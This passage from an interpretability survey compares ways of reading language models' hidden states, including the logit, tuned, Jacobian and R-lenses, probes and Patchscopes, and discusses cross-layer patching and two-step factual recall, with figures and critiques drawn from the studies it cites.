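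On the 48-layer version of GPT-2, the lens often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. An exception in the same post shows why the position matters. The prompt has one sentence about what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and a second, similar sentence that stops just before that word. The model correctly predicts "plasma" again, but the lens at the final position shows it only in the very last layers. At the first "plasma", the word stays visible to the lens for much longer than most input tokens do. The word probably appears late at the final position because attention moves it there late, not because it needs some 40 layers of processing.

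The logit lens worked less well on other models of that generation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, and that it was unreliable on BLOOM. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, first applies a matrix *A* and an offset *b*, trained separately for each layer to match the model's final prediction:

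softmax(*W* norm(*Ah* + *b*))

A map with no nonlinear step worked in the layers where the logit lens had failed, so the problem in the early layers seems to have been the format of the hidden state.

A more recent result casts doubt on this for the earliest layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined the components of the tuned lens separately in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the matrix *A* had almost no effect, and the advantage over the logit lens came from the offset *b*. The offset is the same for every input, so at these depths the tuned lens predicted better without extracting anything more from the state. Presumably, it shifted probability toward common tokens.

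Usable information excludes such a gain because it subtracts what the reader can achieve without the state, but measures of how well a lens predicts the text, such as perplexity, include it. GPT-Neo may behave differently from Sonnet 4.5, but the tuned lens's early success on GPT-Neo is weak evidence about format unless the gain remains without the offset.

### Maps for single relations, and probes

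A linear reader can also specialize in one kind of fact. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tested maps for relations such as country to capital. The map takes *s*, the hidden state at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and approximates *o*, the final state from which the model predicts the answer:

*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

The matrix *W* here is an average of the model's Jacobians at a few example subjects, not the unembedding. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The factor β strengthens the part that depends on the subject. A map's faithfulness is how often its top answer matches the model's, whether or not the model is right.

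The maps did better than guessing on most relations. For company CEOs, no linear method exceeded 6 percent, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies when prompted. The paper concludes that the model uses some nonlinear process for those answers.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5 percent faithfulness for capitals and 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They tried six source layers from 5 to 23 for each relation and kept the best, so faithfulness for fathers was no higher than 7.5 percent at any of them. If the only problem were too little processing at the subject's token, one of the deeper layers should have done better.

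They also built a reader that uses no information about the relation. It takes the subject's state in a neutral prompt of the form "… is known for" and ranks every token in the vocabulary. The higher it ranked the model's answers for a relation, the better that relation's linear map tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. This fits the idea that a linear map succeeds when the subject's state already represents the answer prominently. For example, a country's capital is a prominent fact about it, whereas a person usually isn't known for who their father is.

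The individual scores are less reliable. The capital relation covers only 24 countries, and Rohweder and colleagues scored the maps partly on subjects they had used to fit them. For universities, the model's first answer token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map can score well without identifying where anyone studied. Still, the gap between capitals and fathers is large enough to make it hard to name a single layer at which a subject's state becomes usable.

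A probe has even more freedom, because it learns whichever direction best separates its labeled examples. The blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* compares two concepts in Gemma 3 1B. A probe could read one perfectly at layer 0, because the word itself reveals it. The other, which depends on combining words, became fully readable only over layers 1 to 8. The post rightly avoids concluding that the model computes negation at layer 8, since it may have taken attention those layers just to bring the relevant words together.

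### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the averaged slopes of the relation maps but doesn't limit them to one relation. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it to find words that a model is in a position to produce, now or later in the text.

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the state at position *i* after layer ℓ. The remaining layers carry the change forward, and the final state at position *j* shifts by approximately *J*δ, where *J* is the Jacobian between the two states. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

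*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(*j*, *L*) / ∂*h*(*i*, ℓ) over prompts, positions *i* and positions *j* ≥ *i*

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*(ℓ) *h*))

By default, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. They run backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, once for each number in the final state. Each run gives one row of every layer's Jacobian. They average because the Jacobian from a single text mostly reflects how a concept is used in that text, and averaging keeps the effects that are common to many texts.

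The rotation example shows why the J-lens should help where the logit lens fails. If the remaining layers only rotated the state by a matrix *R*, then *J*(ℓ) would equal *R*, and the J-lens would recover the model's prediction exactly. The logit lens would leave out the rotation and return nonsense. Near the end of the network, *J*(ℓ) approaches the identity matrix, so the two lenses agree.

The J-lens also includes a state's effect on predictions at later positions. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word right after "Jordan" is unlikely to be "basketball", but the state at "Jordan" can still make "basketball" more likely a few tokens later. Including later positions may matter more than the change of coordinates, since versions of the lens restricted to the current position beat the logit lens only slightly. If so, part of what looks like a format problem arises because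 the logit lens decodes the state as a prediction of the next token when the state holds information the model will use later.

In Neuronpedia's online demonstration *Jacobian lens*, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" is at the top of its J-lens readout.

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100, as percentages of its depth. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third, abstract concepts from about layer 38 to layer 92, and the next token after that. In one example, the model is told to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copies the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the readout moves from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and finally to "edly", the next token. Because these readouts all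 come from one position, their order shows that the result of the subtraction becomes readable at a later layer than the square. They don't show that the model did the arithmetic at that token, because attention could have brought in each result from other positions.

To compare the lenses systematically, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and large on others, such as misspelled words, and the tuned lens came last. On a question where the intermediate concept is "Mars" and the answer is "red", the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only word fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens already shows "red"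 at layer 38.

Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens produces "red" early because it predicts what kind of word is coming and outputs the most likely word of that kind. "Red" would be a good guess for any question about a color, so its early appearance doesn't prove that the answer is ready at layer 38. A matched question about a blue planet would help to distinguish a guess from a readout.

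The order reverses when the lenses are scored on how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is the best at every depth and the J-lens is the worst, behind even the logit lens in most layers. The same lens can therefore make an early layer look empty or informative, depending on whether it is scored on predicting the next token or on identifying a concept the model is using.

### Results on smaller models

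The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. Across 60 prompts, the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Averaging over 150 text samples instead of 30 made no real difference. The choice of measure explains part of this, since the J-lens also predicts the next token poorly in Sonnet 4.5. But it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens further ahead, which is much closer to its intended use. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so there may have been little difference in format for the J-lens to correct.

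The same test showed that when lenses are scored by rank, a lens can improve its score by favoring common tokens, whatever the state contains. With only the largest 1 percent of its entries kept, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers in GPT-2 Small, but its top word was always one of the same nine filler tokens across all 60 prompts.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, compared the lenses on larger models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers at predicting the model's top next token. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens did better, predicting that token 10.7 percent of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7 percent for the logit lens. Both figures are low, as expected in layers that represent concepts other than the next word.

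Even in the 1.5B model, the J-lens did better than the logit lens on a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. The J-lens ranked "Paris" near the top of the vocabulary between layers 7 and 13, while the logit lens did not do so until about layer 22. This example is limited evidence, because Paris is also the city where the Eiffel Tower is. The J-lens could have picked up that association before the model had computed anything about France or its capital.

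*The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, ran the six test sets from Gurnee and colleagues on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six. On misspelled words, it scored 0.78 against 0.43, where 1 means the lens always ranks the intended word first. So small size alone doesn't explain the failure on GPT-2. The choice of measure and the model family probably matter as much as size.

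*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, supports using the J-lens as a practical tool. Ten short text samples are enough to produce a serviceable lens, and it can suggest explanations that a researcher had not considered. According to the review, however, the lens will probably produce many false positives and miss some important things. A word in the readout is therefore a reason to run a further test, and a word's absence from an early layer's readout is weak evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

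### How much of the early noise comes from the lens

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the J-lens finds so little in the first third of the network. The early states may contain nothing that a linear method could express in words, or the lens may fail to detect what they contain.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when the averaged Jacobian is a good way to read a hidden state. They compare it with the linear map that best predicts the average final state at the current and later positions. If the hidden states follow a normal distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals the matrix of that map. Otherwise the two can differ, even when a linear map could predict the average final state perfectly.

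For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number *h* and the remaining layers compute *h*³. The slope at *h* is 3*h*². If *h* follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If *h* is always very close to +1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of about 1 because *h*³ is almost equal to *h*. This mismatch affects only the scale when there is one number, but when there are thousands, each stretched by a different factor, the lens could point to the wrong words.

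Even the best linear map leaves another error, because a linear map can't reproduce a curve. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the source layer gets closer to the end of the network. So the J-lens would get better with depth even if early states were just as informative as later ones. Early layers also need more text before the average settles, according to *Anthropic's J-lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method.

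XOR is an extreme case of the second error. With the bits written as +1 and −1, XOR is the product *ab* with its sign reversed. Its slope with respect to *a* is −*b*, which averages to 0, and the same holds for *b*. If the remaining layers still have to multiply *a* and *b*, the averaged Jacobian is zero and the J-lens reads nothing, as does every other linear reader. The blank readout correctly reflects that the model has not yet computed the product.

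*R-lens* gives the best evidence that much of the early noise comes from the lens. It leaves the model's hidden states and the unembedding alone and changes only the rules for computing the derivatives. For example, it treats the divisor in each normalization step as a constant, which reduces the errors that build up over many layers. The post reports when each lens first shows a related word at a given token:

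| Token | Related word | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | layer 2 | layer 14 |
| "Jordan" | "basketball" | layer 4 | layer 20 |
| "aganst" (misspelled) | "against" | layer 4 | never |

These are selected examples, but the R-lens also recovered more intermediate concepts on average in all but the smallest models tested, and its lead grew with model size. The J-lens needs 12 more layers than the R-lens to read "Japan" from the state at "sushi", but both lenses read identical states, so a linear reader doesn't need that extra processing.

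They also don't show that the state at "sushi" contains "Japan" as a separate piece of information at layer 2. A linear map can turn the direction for "sushi" into the direction for "Japan", because the remaining layers make that association and the map summarizes what they do. The post tested whether the directions matter to the model by removing them from the first half of the layers. In most models, removing the R-lens directions lowered accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing those of the other lenses. But the direction for "Japan" may overlap with the one for "sushi", in which case removing it also damages the model's representation of sushi.

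The same caution applies to the probes in that post, which set a rough limit on how early a lens could succeed. They had to tell apart ten known concepts, such as ten famous athletes. They can do this from the names alone, so near-perfect accuracy in an early layer doesn't mean the model has retrieved any facts about the athletes.

### Format or missing computation

If a fitted linear map recovers a prediction that the logit lens misses, and the map's success depends on the input, then the state can be read without further nonlinear processing, and the logit lens failed because of the state's format. By this test, many states are usable at much earlier layers than the logit lens suggests. However, the map may do some of what the remaining layers normally do, such as getting from a food to its country, so the result doesn't show that the model has finished working out the fact.

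If every linear reader fails at one layer and succeeds at a later one, the model probably did some nonlinear processing in between. To attribute the change to processing at the token itself, a researcher also has to rule out that attention brought in the answer from another position. For company CEOs and people's fathers, linear maps fail at the subject's token in every layer tested, yet the model often produces an answer at the final position.

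Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues gives more direct evidence of nonlinear processing, and its main measure doesn't rely on a lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the state at the mixed token lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the state moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about layer 38 of 100, it stayed near one country's state or the other's and switched abruptly at a threshold.

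A linear map can't turn a smooth mixture into a sharp choice, so the first third of the network does some nonlinear processing here. It is less clear how much of this processing an ordinary prompt needs. Unmixed countries appeared in the J-lens after only a few layers, and text never gives a model a token that is 60 percent one country and 40 percent another. The extra layers seem to matter most when the model has to settle something the input leaves open.

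A linear readout also can't show what the model's own nonlinear layers could do with an early state. For example, a reader that can multiply can compute the XOR of *a* and *b* without needing the state from a deeper layer. Patchscopes inserts the state into another prompt, where the model's remaining layers act as a nonlinear reader. The layer that is easiest to read is also often not the best one to edit.

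## Moving a hidden state to a different layer of another prompt

Patching a hidden state into a different layer of another prompt lets a researcher vary the source and target layers separately, which same-layer swaps don't allow, while still using the model's own layers to read the state. Varying the two layers separately requires changing the distance between them. One test in *Auto-Patching* (2025) keeps that distance fixed, with the target layer always five layers below the source layer.

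In most of these experiments, early target layers work best and middle source layers work better than late ones, which is close to the opposite of the claim. A study of audio models found the reverse for target layers. Some of the advantage of early target layers comes from flaws in the method and from facts that the model adds after the patch.

### How Patchscopes works

Patchscopes uses a patch to make a model put one of its own hidden states into words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", where the goal is to find out what the state at "It" represents. The method has four steps:

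1. Run the model on this source prompt and save the hidden state at "It" after the chosen source layer.
2. If necessary, convert the state, for example to fit a different model.
3. Run the model on a target prompt, here "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", up to the target layer.
4. Replace the state at "?" with the saved one, run the remaining layers, and read what the model writes.

The target prompt repeats words in a pattern, so the model should name whatever the inserted state represents. When the state comes from layer 4, the model outputs "Patchscopes", which means that the state at "It" already encodes what the pronoun refers to.

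The target prompt contains none of the source text, so the layers after the patch can't collect anything more from the source prompt. Any information about the source prompt in the output has to come from the single patched vector.

To produce descriptions, a different target prompt lists a few names with short explanations, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with the placeholder "x". Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the early layers of Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer chat model, and inserted it at "x".

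| Layer | What the model writes | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" | Wales |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" | Wales |
| 4 | A title of female sovereigns and queens consort | A princess or queen in general |
| 5 | A title of the wife of the Prince of Wales | Any Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles | Diana |

The state at "Wales" is readable from the first layer, where "Country in the United Kingdom" correctly describes Wales, even though the full name refers to Diana. Over the next five layers, attention brings in the rest of the name, starting with the nearest words. In Vicuna, the state for "Paris Hilton" similarly describes a type of pasta at layer 1 (apparently from the token "ton", as in rigatoni), a hotel company at layer 2, and the socialite at layer 5. In Pythia 12B, the state for "Alexander the Great"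 describes Great Britain and then the Great Depression before it describes the ancient ruler at layer 5. These layers change what the state describes, but it is readable throughout.

In these examples the target layer equals the source layer, so a later source layer still leaves fewer layers after the patch. Hussein and colleagues avoided this by inserting the state from each source layer into the first layer of the target prompt. A second language model then rated how well each description matched Wikipedia's. In a 40-layer model, names typically resolved before layer 20. More processing before the patch therefore helps even with the target layer fixed, but it does so largely by adding information from neighboring tokens, and this happens in the first half of the network.

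### Predictions, attributes and descriptions

Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. One was to recover a model's next-token prediction from its intermediate states. They used 2,000 text samples and four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and counted how often each method's top token matched the model's final choice. From layer 10 upward, the repetition prompt beat both the logit lens and a linear map fitted for each layer, in all four models. The gain reached 98 percent in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, every method did badly, and the fitted map was slightly ahead.

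The source and target layers were again equal, and the prompt ended at the patched token, so the experiment was a same-layer swap at the final position. Its score must reach 100 percent at the last layer. The rise with depth therefore partly follows from the setup, but the comparison between methods at any one layer is fair. At layer 20 of a 40-layer model, the patch gives the state another 20 layers of processing, while the lenses give it none. The patch's higher score suggests that many middle-layer states already determine the next token but still need nonlinear processing to reveal it. The repetition examples also help, since a target prompt made of padding did worse overall.

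Of the three tasks, only the attribute task varied the source and target layers independently. It covered 12 kinds of facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. For a fact about the United States, the researchers took the hidden state at "States" from five snippets of Wikipedia text and inserted it at "x" in a prompt such as "The largest city in x". The patch succeeded if the right answer appeared in the next 20 tokens. They included only facts that GPT-J could give correctly when prompted normally, and compared patching with a probe trained at each layer.

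| Fact | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Food's country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Object's category | 65.6% | 54.8% |

These are averages over all source layers. Patchscopes did significantly better on six of the 12 kinds of facts and significantly worse only on object categories.

The gap for CEOs overstates the difference in what the two methods can read. A probe can only choose among answers in its training data, and few people run more than one company, so it would usually fail on a new company even if the hidden state contained the CEO's name. The linear relation maps don't have this limitation, but they never exceeded 6 percent for CEOs in the same model. The nonlinear layers after the patch therefore probably do help, though perhaps by looking up the CEO themselves.

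Success was highest when both the source layer and the target layer were in the early to middle part of the network. States from late source layers did worse even when the target layer was early. For example, moving a state from layer 24 to layer 8 tends to work less well than moving one from layer 8 to layer 8, even though the layer 24 state has had 16 more layers of processing. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think that late states have shifted toward predicting the next word, which makes other attributes harder to extract. They point out that linear relation maps also get worse at late layers, except when the attribute is the next word.

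They used the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a dataset of factual questions. They inserted states from each of Vicuna's first ten layers into the same layer of the description prompt and measured the word overlap between the generated descriptions and Wikipedia's short descriptions. Overlap increased over the first five layers and then slowly declined. It was lower for the least popular subjects. The decline may have little to do with the inserted states, because the placeholder can interfere.

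### Placeholder contamination and the choice of target layer

A patch replaces the placeholder only from the target layer upward. In the layers below, the placeholder's position still holds the states of the letter "x", and every token the model generates afterward can attend to them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. Very little of the original "x" remains when the target layer is 1, but when it is 10, later tokens can attend to "x" in the lower layers and to the inserted state in the rest.

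Vicuna describes Paris Hilton correctly at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it writes "Placeholder for a variable or concept". For "James Bond" at layer 10, it mixes the placeholder with the character and describes a variable that stands for the number of a film in the series. The examples from Pythia 12B contain no such failures through layer 10, so some models seem more prone to them than others.

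A later target layer leaves fewer layers to process the inserted state, but it also leaves the hidden states of "x" in place at more layers, so contamination complicates comparisons between target layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues blame contamination for the low success of late target layers in the attribute task, where the answer can come up to 20 tokens after the patch. Based on two-step questions, Hussein and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the model has probably shifted "from sense-making to decoding" by the later layers. If contamination is the cause, a better method could make late target layers work, but changing the placeholder could not fix a shift to decoding, which would be a property of the model.

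Patching between models helps separate the two explanations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the next-token task with states from a smaller model inserted into a larger one, from Vicuna 7B to 13B and from Pythia 6.9B to 12B. They read a single token at the patched position, so no later token could pick up information from the placeholder. They also fitted linear maps between the layers of the two models, which should remove much of any format difference. Inserting the state into an early layer of the larger model still worked best, although pairs of layers at matching depths also did well. So contamination can't fully explain the advantage of early target layers.

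The scoring of the attribute task is a separate problem, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues count a source layer as successful if any target layer produces the answer. This gives each state in GPT-J 28 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 76 percent of the time. Real attempts often succeed or fail together, so the inflation is smaller, but the 47.8 percent for CEOs still depends on picking the best target layer for each example after checking the answer. It is closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy a researcher would get with one fixed pair of layers.

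*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower success rates for a single pair of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Patchscopes found a country's currency 31 percent of the time under the any-layer rule, averaged over source layers 1 to 15. It succeeded 9 percent of the time when states from layer 15 were inserted only into the first layer. This comparison changes the source layer along with the scoring rule, so the rule may not account for the entire drop. Across six kinds of facts, the single pair scored between 4 and 22 percent, so a middle source layer and an early target layer, roughly the combination suggested by GPT-J's results, don't guarantee success.

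### From layer 12 to layer 2, and from layer 25 to layer 17

Early target layers had a larger advantage in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026), which replaces an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital" with a single vector. A small trained network assigns a weight to each token of the instruction, and the vector is the weighted sum of the tokens' hidden states. The researchers insert this vector at a placeholder in a second prompt that contains only the input, such as "Italy", and the model should answer "Rome". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this reached 85.4 percent accuracy on test prompts, compared with 86.9 percent for the full instruction and 34.0 percent for a placeholder without the patch. On kinds of tasks that the weighting network had not seen in training, it reached 63.0 percent, compared with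 95.0 percent for the full instruction.

To choose the layers, Ardoin and colleagues trained the weighting network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) on many pairs of source and target layers. A coarse search narrowed the choice to pairs near source layer 10 and target layer 4, and a finer search found that source layer 12 and target layer 2 worked best. They suggest that inserting the vector early leaves more layers to process and integrate it. This is the opposite of the claim about target layers. The result does support a moderate amount of processing for source layers, since states from the middle of the network worked best.

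The scores in this search are training accuracies on a subset of the tasks, so they partly reflect how quickly the network learns good weights for each pair. Training probably didn't translate the states into the format of layer 2, though, because a weighted sum can only mix states from layer 12 and can't rotate or otherwise convert them. Layer 2 and later layers must be able to use layer-12 vectors more or less as they are.

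Ardoin and colleagues also built a vector without training, for the capitals task on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They gave later tokens larger weights and put extra weight on "capital", "city" and the final token. This vector reached 85.1 percent accuracy when moved from layer 12 to layer 2. With the same method on the chat version, accuracy stayed close to 5.9 percent at every target layer, so success depends on more than the choice of layers.

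The researchers scaled the untrained vector to a length of 100,000, far longer than an ordinary hidden state. The model can still run because each layer normalizes its input, but anything the remaining layers add at the placeholder's position is tiny compared with the vector. The placeholder's state should therefore keep nearly the same direction through those layers, so in this case at least, they hardly transform the vector. An early target layer probably helps because it gives other tokens more layers in which to attend to the vector.

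A study of audio models suggests the opposite. In *Why Can't They Remember?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that listen to spoken conversations. The first turn has a background sound, such as rain, and after up to 16 turns the model has to identify it in a multiple-choice question. When Qwen2.5-Omni answered incorrectly, the researchers replaced its hidden state at the final position with a state from another conversation that had the same sound and a correct answer. They did this at layer 25 of 28, where a probe identified the sound most accurately. In 16-turn conversations, this raised accuracy on the failed questions from 0.13 to 0.75. Accuracy was 0.17 with a state from a conversation with a different sound, and 0.22 with a state from another failed conversation with the same sound.

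They then kept the source layer fixed and changed only the target layer. Inserting the state at the same layer or up to four layers higher worked well in both models tested, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen2-Audio. Inserting it eight layers lower gained at most 7 percentage points. The state had received the same amount of processing in each case, so this is evidence that a later target layer can work better.

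The inserted state contains the same information whichever layer it goes into, so the failure at the lower layer has to come from what the additional layers do with it. Xiao and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the recoverable information about the sound lies in the middle to upper layers, but that doesn't follow.

The position of the patch probably explains much of the difference from the compression study. A late patch at the final position can succeed by copying the answer. The state from layer 25 comes from a run in which the model was about to name the right sound, and only three layers remain to change that. The compressed instruction is placed at a placeholder before the input, where a patch in the last layers would have almost no effect. It also contains a task rather than an answer, so the model needs more layers to apply it to "Italy".

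Other parts of the conversation may also override an early patch. In 16-turn conversations, a probe at the final position could barely identify the sound up to layer 15, and its accuracy then rose sharply between layers 16 and 21. A patch at layer 17, eight layers below layer 25, comes before most of this rise. The later layers still collect information from a conversation that the model has already failed to process correctly, and this information may overwrite the inserted state. A patch at layer 25 comes after the model has finished collecting it. The compression prompt has no such competing content, since it contains little besides the placeholder and the input.

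Layer 17 may also be unable to use the format of a state from layer 25, even though layer 2 of Llama can use a state from layer 12. States near the end of the network mostly represent the upcoming output, so they may be worse input for earlier layers than states from the middle. Xiao and colleagues found signs of a format problem within a single layer. On questions the model got wrong, a probe at layer 25 still identified the sound 48 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance, but the model couldn't use that information. Fitting a linear map from layer-25 states to layer-17 states would help to test whether format is the problem at layer 17. If the converted state still failed there, the rest of the conversation would be the more likely cause.

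Ardoin and colleagues' untrained vector also worked at layer 2, though only on one task and one version of the model, so training explains less than it first seems to. The size of the inserted vector could matter in both studies. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) controlled for size in a same-layer experiment by pushing hidden states toward their values in a clean run by the same distance at every layer. The average improvement in the answer's margin grew from 0.023 at layer 40 to 0.465 at layer 54, then fell to 0.417 at the latest layer, 56. Larger vectors therefore don't explain the rise in that experiment.

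### Knowledge added after the patch

Inserting a state at an early target layer also leaves the model the most layers in which to recall facts that the state lacks, such as the name of a CEO when the state identifies only the company. High accuracy at an early target layer is therefore weak evidence that the state already held the attribute.

Li and colleagues tested how well a model can do the attribute task without a patched hidden state by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the source text and the question as ordinary text. It answered 64 percent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 38 percent for Patchscopes under the generous any-layer rule. For currencies, the figures were 82 and 31 percent. Because the model did better with the text alone than with the patch, a correct answer in this task is no evidence that the state contained anything beyond the input.

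They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the source text from a single hidden state, and asked the question about the reconstructed text. With the better of two reconstruction models, this gave the right currency 44 percent of the time, more often than Patchscopes did. It gave the right answer for an athlete's sport 49 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for Patchscopes. The subject's name seems enough to explain the results for about half of the six kinds of facts. For the others, the hidden states may hold more than the name, or the reconstruction may have lost part of it.

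A better test uses a fact that the model could only have gotten from the source prompt. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, used prompts such as "Here is a purple broccoli". They took the state at "broccoli" and inserted it at "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?" If the answer is "purple", the information came from the state. If it is "green", the model has relied on its existing association between broccoli and green.

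When a model strongly preferred one color for an object, its answers included the context's color only 23 to 48 percent of the time across four models. This fell to between 5 and 18 percent when the prompt gave a few examples instead of two options. Patchscopes recovered the context's color more often when the model had no strong preference, and Gong and colleagues put the average loss from the preference at 18.84 percent. So neither a wrong answer about a color nor a right answer about a currency shows whether the state contained that information.

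Gong and colleagues also tried to subtract the model's prior belief. They ran the same question with the word "broccoli" in place of the patch and corrected the scores:

corrected logits = (1 + α) × patched logits − α × unpatched logits

Suppose the logit of "purple" minus the logit of "green" is −3 without the patch and −1 with it. The patch moves the model toward "purple", but the model still answers "green". With α = 1, the corrected difference is 2 × (−1) − (−3) = 1, so the answer becomes "purple". In Llama-3-8B, one version of this correction raised the share of answers that gave the context's color from 23 to 56 percent.

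The improvement suggests that many of the states contained the color, but doesn't prove it. A state that represents broccoli only vaguely would also weaken the preference for green, and the correction would then amplify that change enough to produce "purple". Applying the correction to the state from "Here is a broccoli", which mentions no color, would show how often this happens.

Questions of this kind would also be better than questions about currencies or CEOs for comparing target layers, because the remaining layers can't look up the answer. If those layers turn "purple" into "green", patching into a later layer should recover the context's color more often, as long as enough layers remain to carry it from "x" to the answer. Gong and colleagues expect patches near the output to fail because the model's prior belief has already determined its answer by then. They decided that searching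 all pairs of layers would take too much computation and patched each model at a single selected layer, such as layer 21 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, so we can't tell from their results which of these effects is stronger.

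## Giving a state extra layers in two-step factual questions

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to look up the song's performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. The prompt contains neither name. Researchers call Lennon the bridge entity. A state that represents Lennon is the result of the first lookup and the input to the second, so the layers before and after it both matter.

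A model can store both facts and still get the question wrong, because each layer can only add information held in its own weights. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) explain this with the same song in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. Suppose only the early layers store the fact that Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. In "The spouse of John Lennon is", the name enters at layer 0, so the early layers can use it. In the two-step question, the model may not identify Lennon until layer 15, after the state has passed the layers that store his spouse's name.

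### Where the bridge and the answer become readable

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on six models. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To remove questions that a model can answer by a shortcut, they ran each one with a part missing. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This left 70,334 to 74,056 questions per model.

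The study compared successes with failures. In a success, the model correctly answers the full question and also the first step when asked it separately. In a failure, it correctly answers each step separately but gets the full question wrong. After sampling to balance the types of bridge entity (the answer to the first step), each group had between 172 and 656 questions.

The measurements concern two tokens: "Imagine", where the first step ends, and "is", the final position. Biran and colleagues inserted the state from each source layer into the Patchscopes description prompt, trying every target layer and sampling three continuations each time. They recorded the first source layer at which any continuation named the entity. These are the averages for successes:

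| Model | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32 layers) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40 layers) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32 layers) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80 layers) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32 layers) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36 layers) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge becomes readable at "Imagine" about 4 to 9 layers before the answer becomes readable at "is". Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers do the first lookup, middle layers pass the result to the final position, and later layers do the second lookup. They blocked attention between the two tokens in windows of seven layers and combined this test with readouts at the final position. They detected relevant information moving from "Imagine" to "is" in 71 to 97 percent of cases.

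The order is less clear at the final position. In three of the six models, the answer is readable there before the bridge is. The averages also cover different sets of questions, because each includes only the cases where the readout worked. In LLaMA 2 7B, the readout worked in 56 percent of successes for the bridge at "Imagine", 41 percent for the bridge at "is" and 73 percent for the answer.

A late bridge at "Imagine" can't be the main cause of failure in every model. If it were, the bridge would consistently become readable later in failures than in successes. This happens in LLaMA 3 8B, where the bridge becomes readable at layer 11.9 in failures and layer 8.9 in successes. But the delay in LLaMA 2 7B is only 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge becomes readable slightly earlier in failures.

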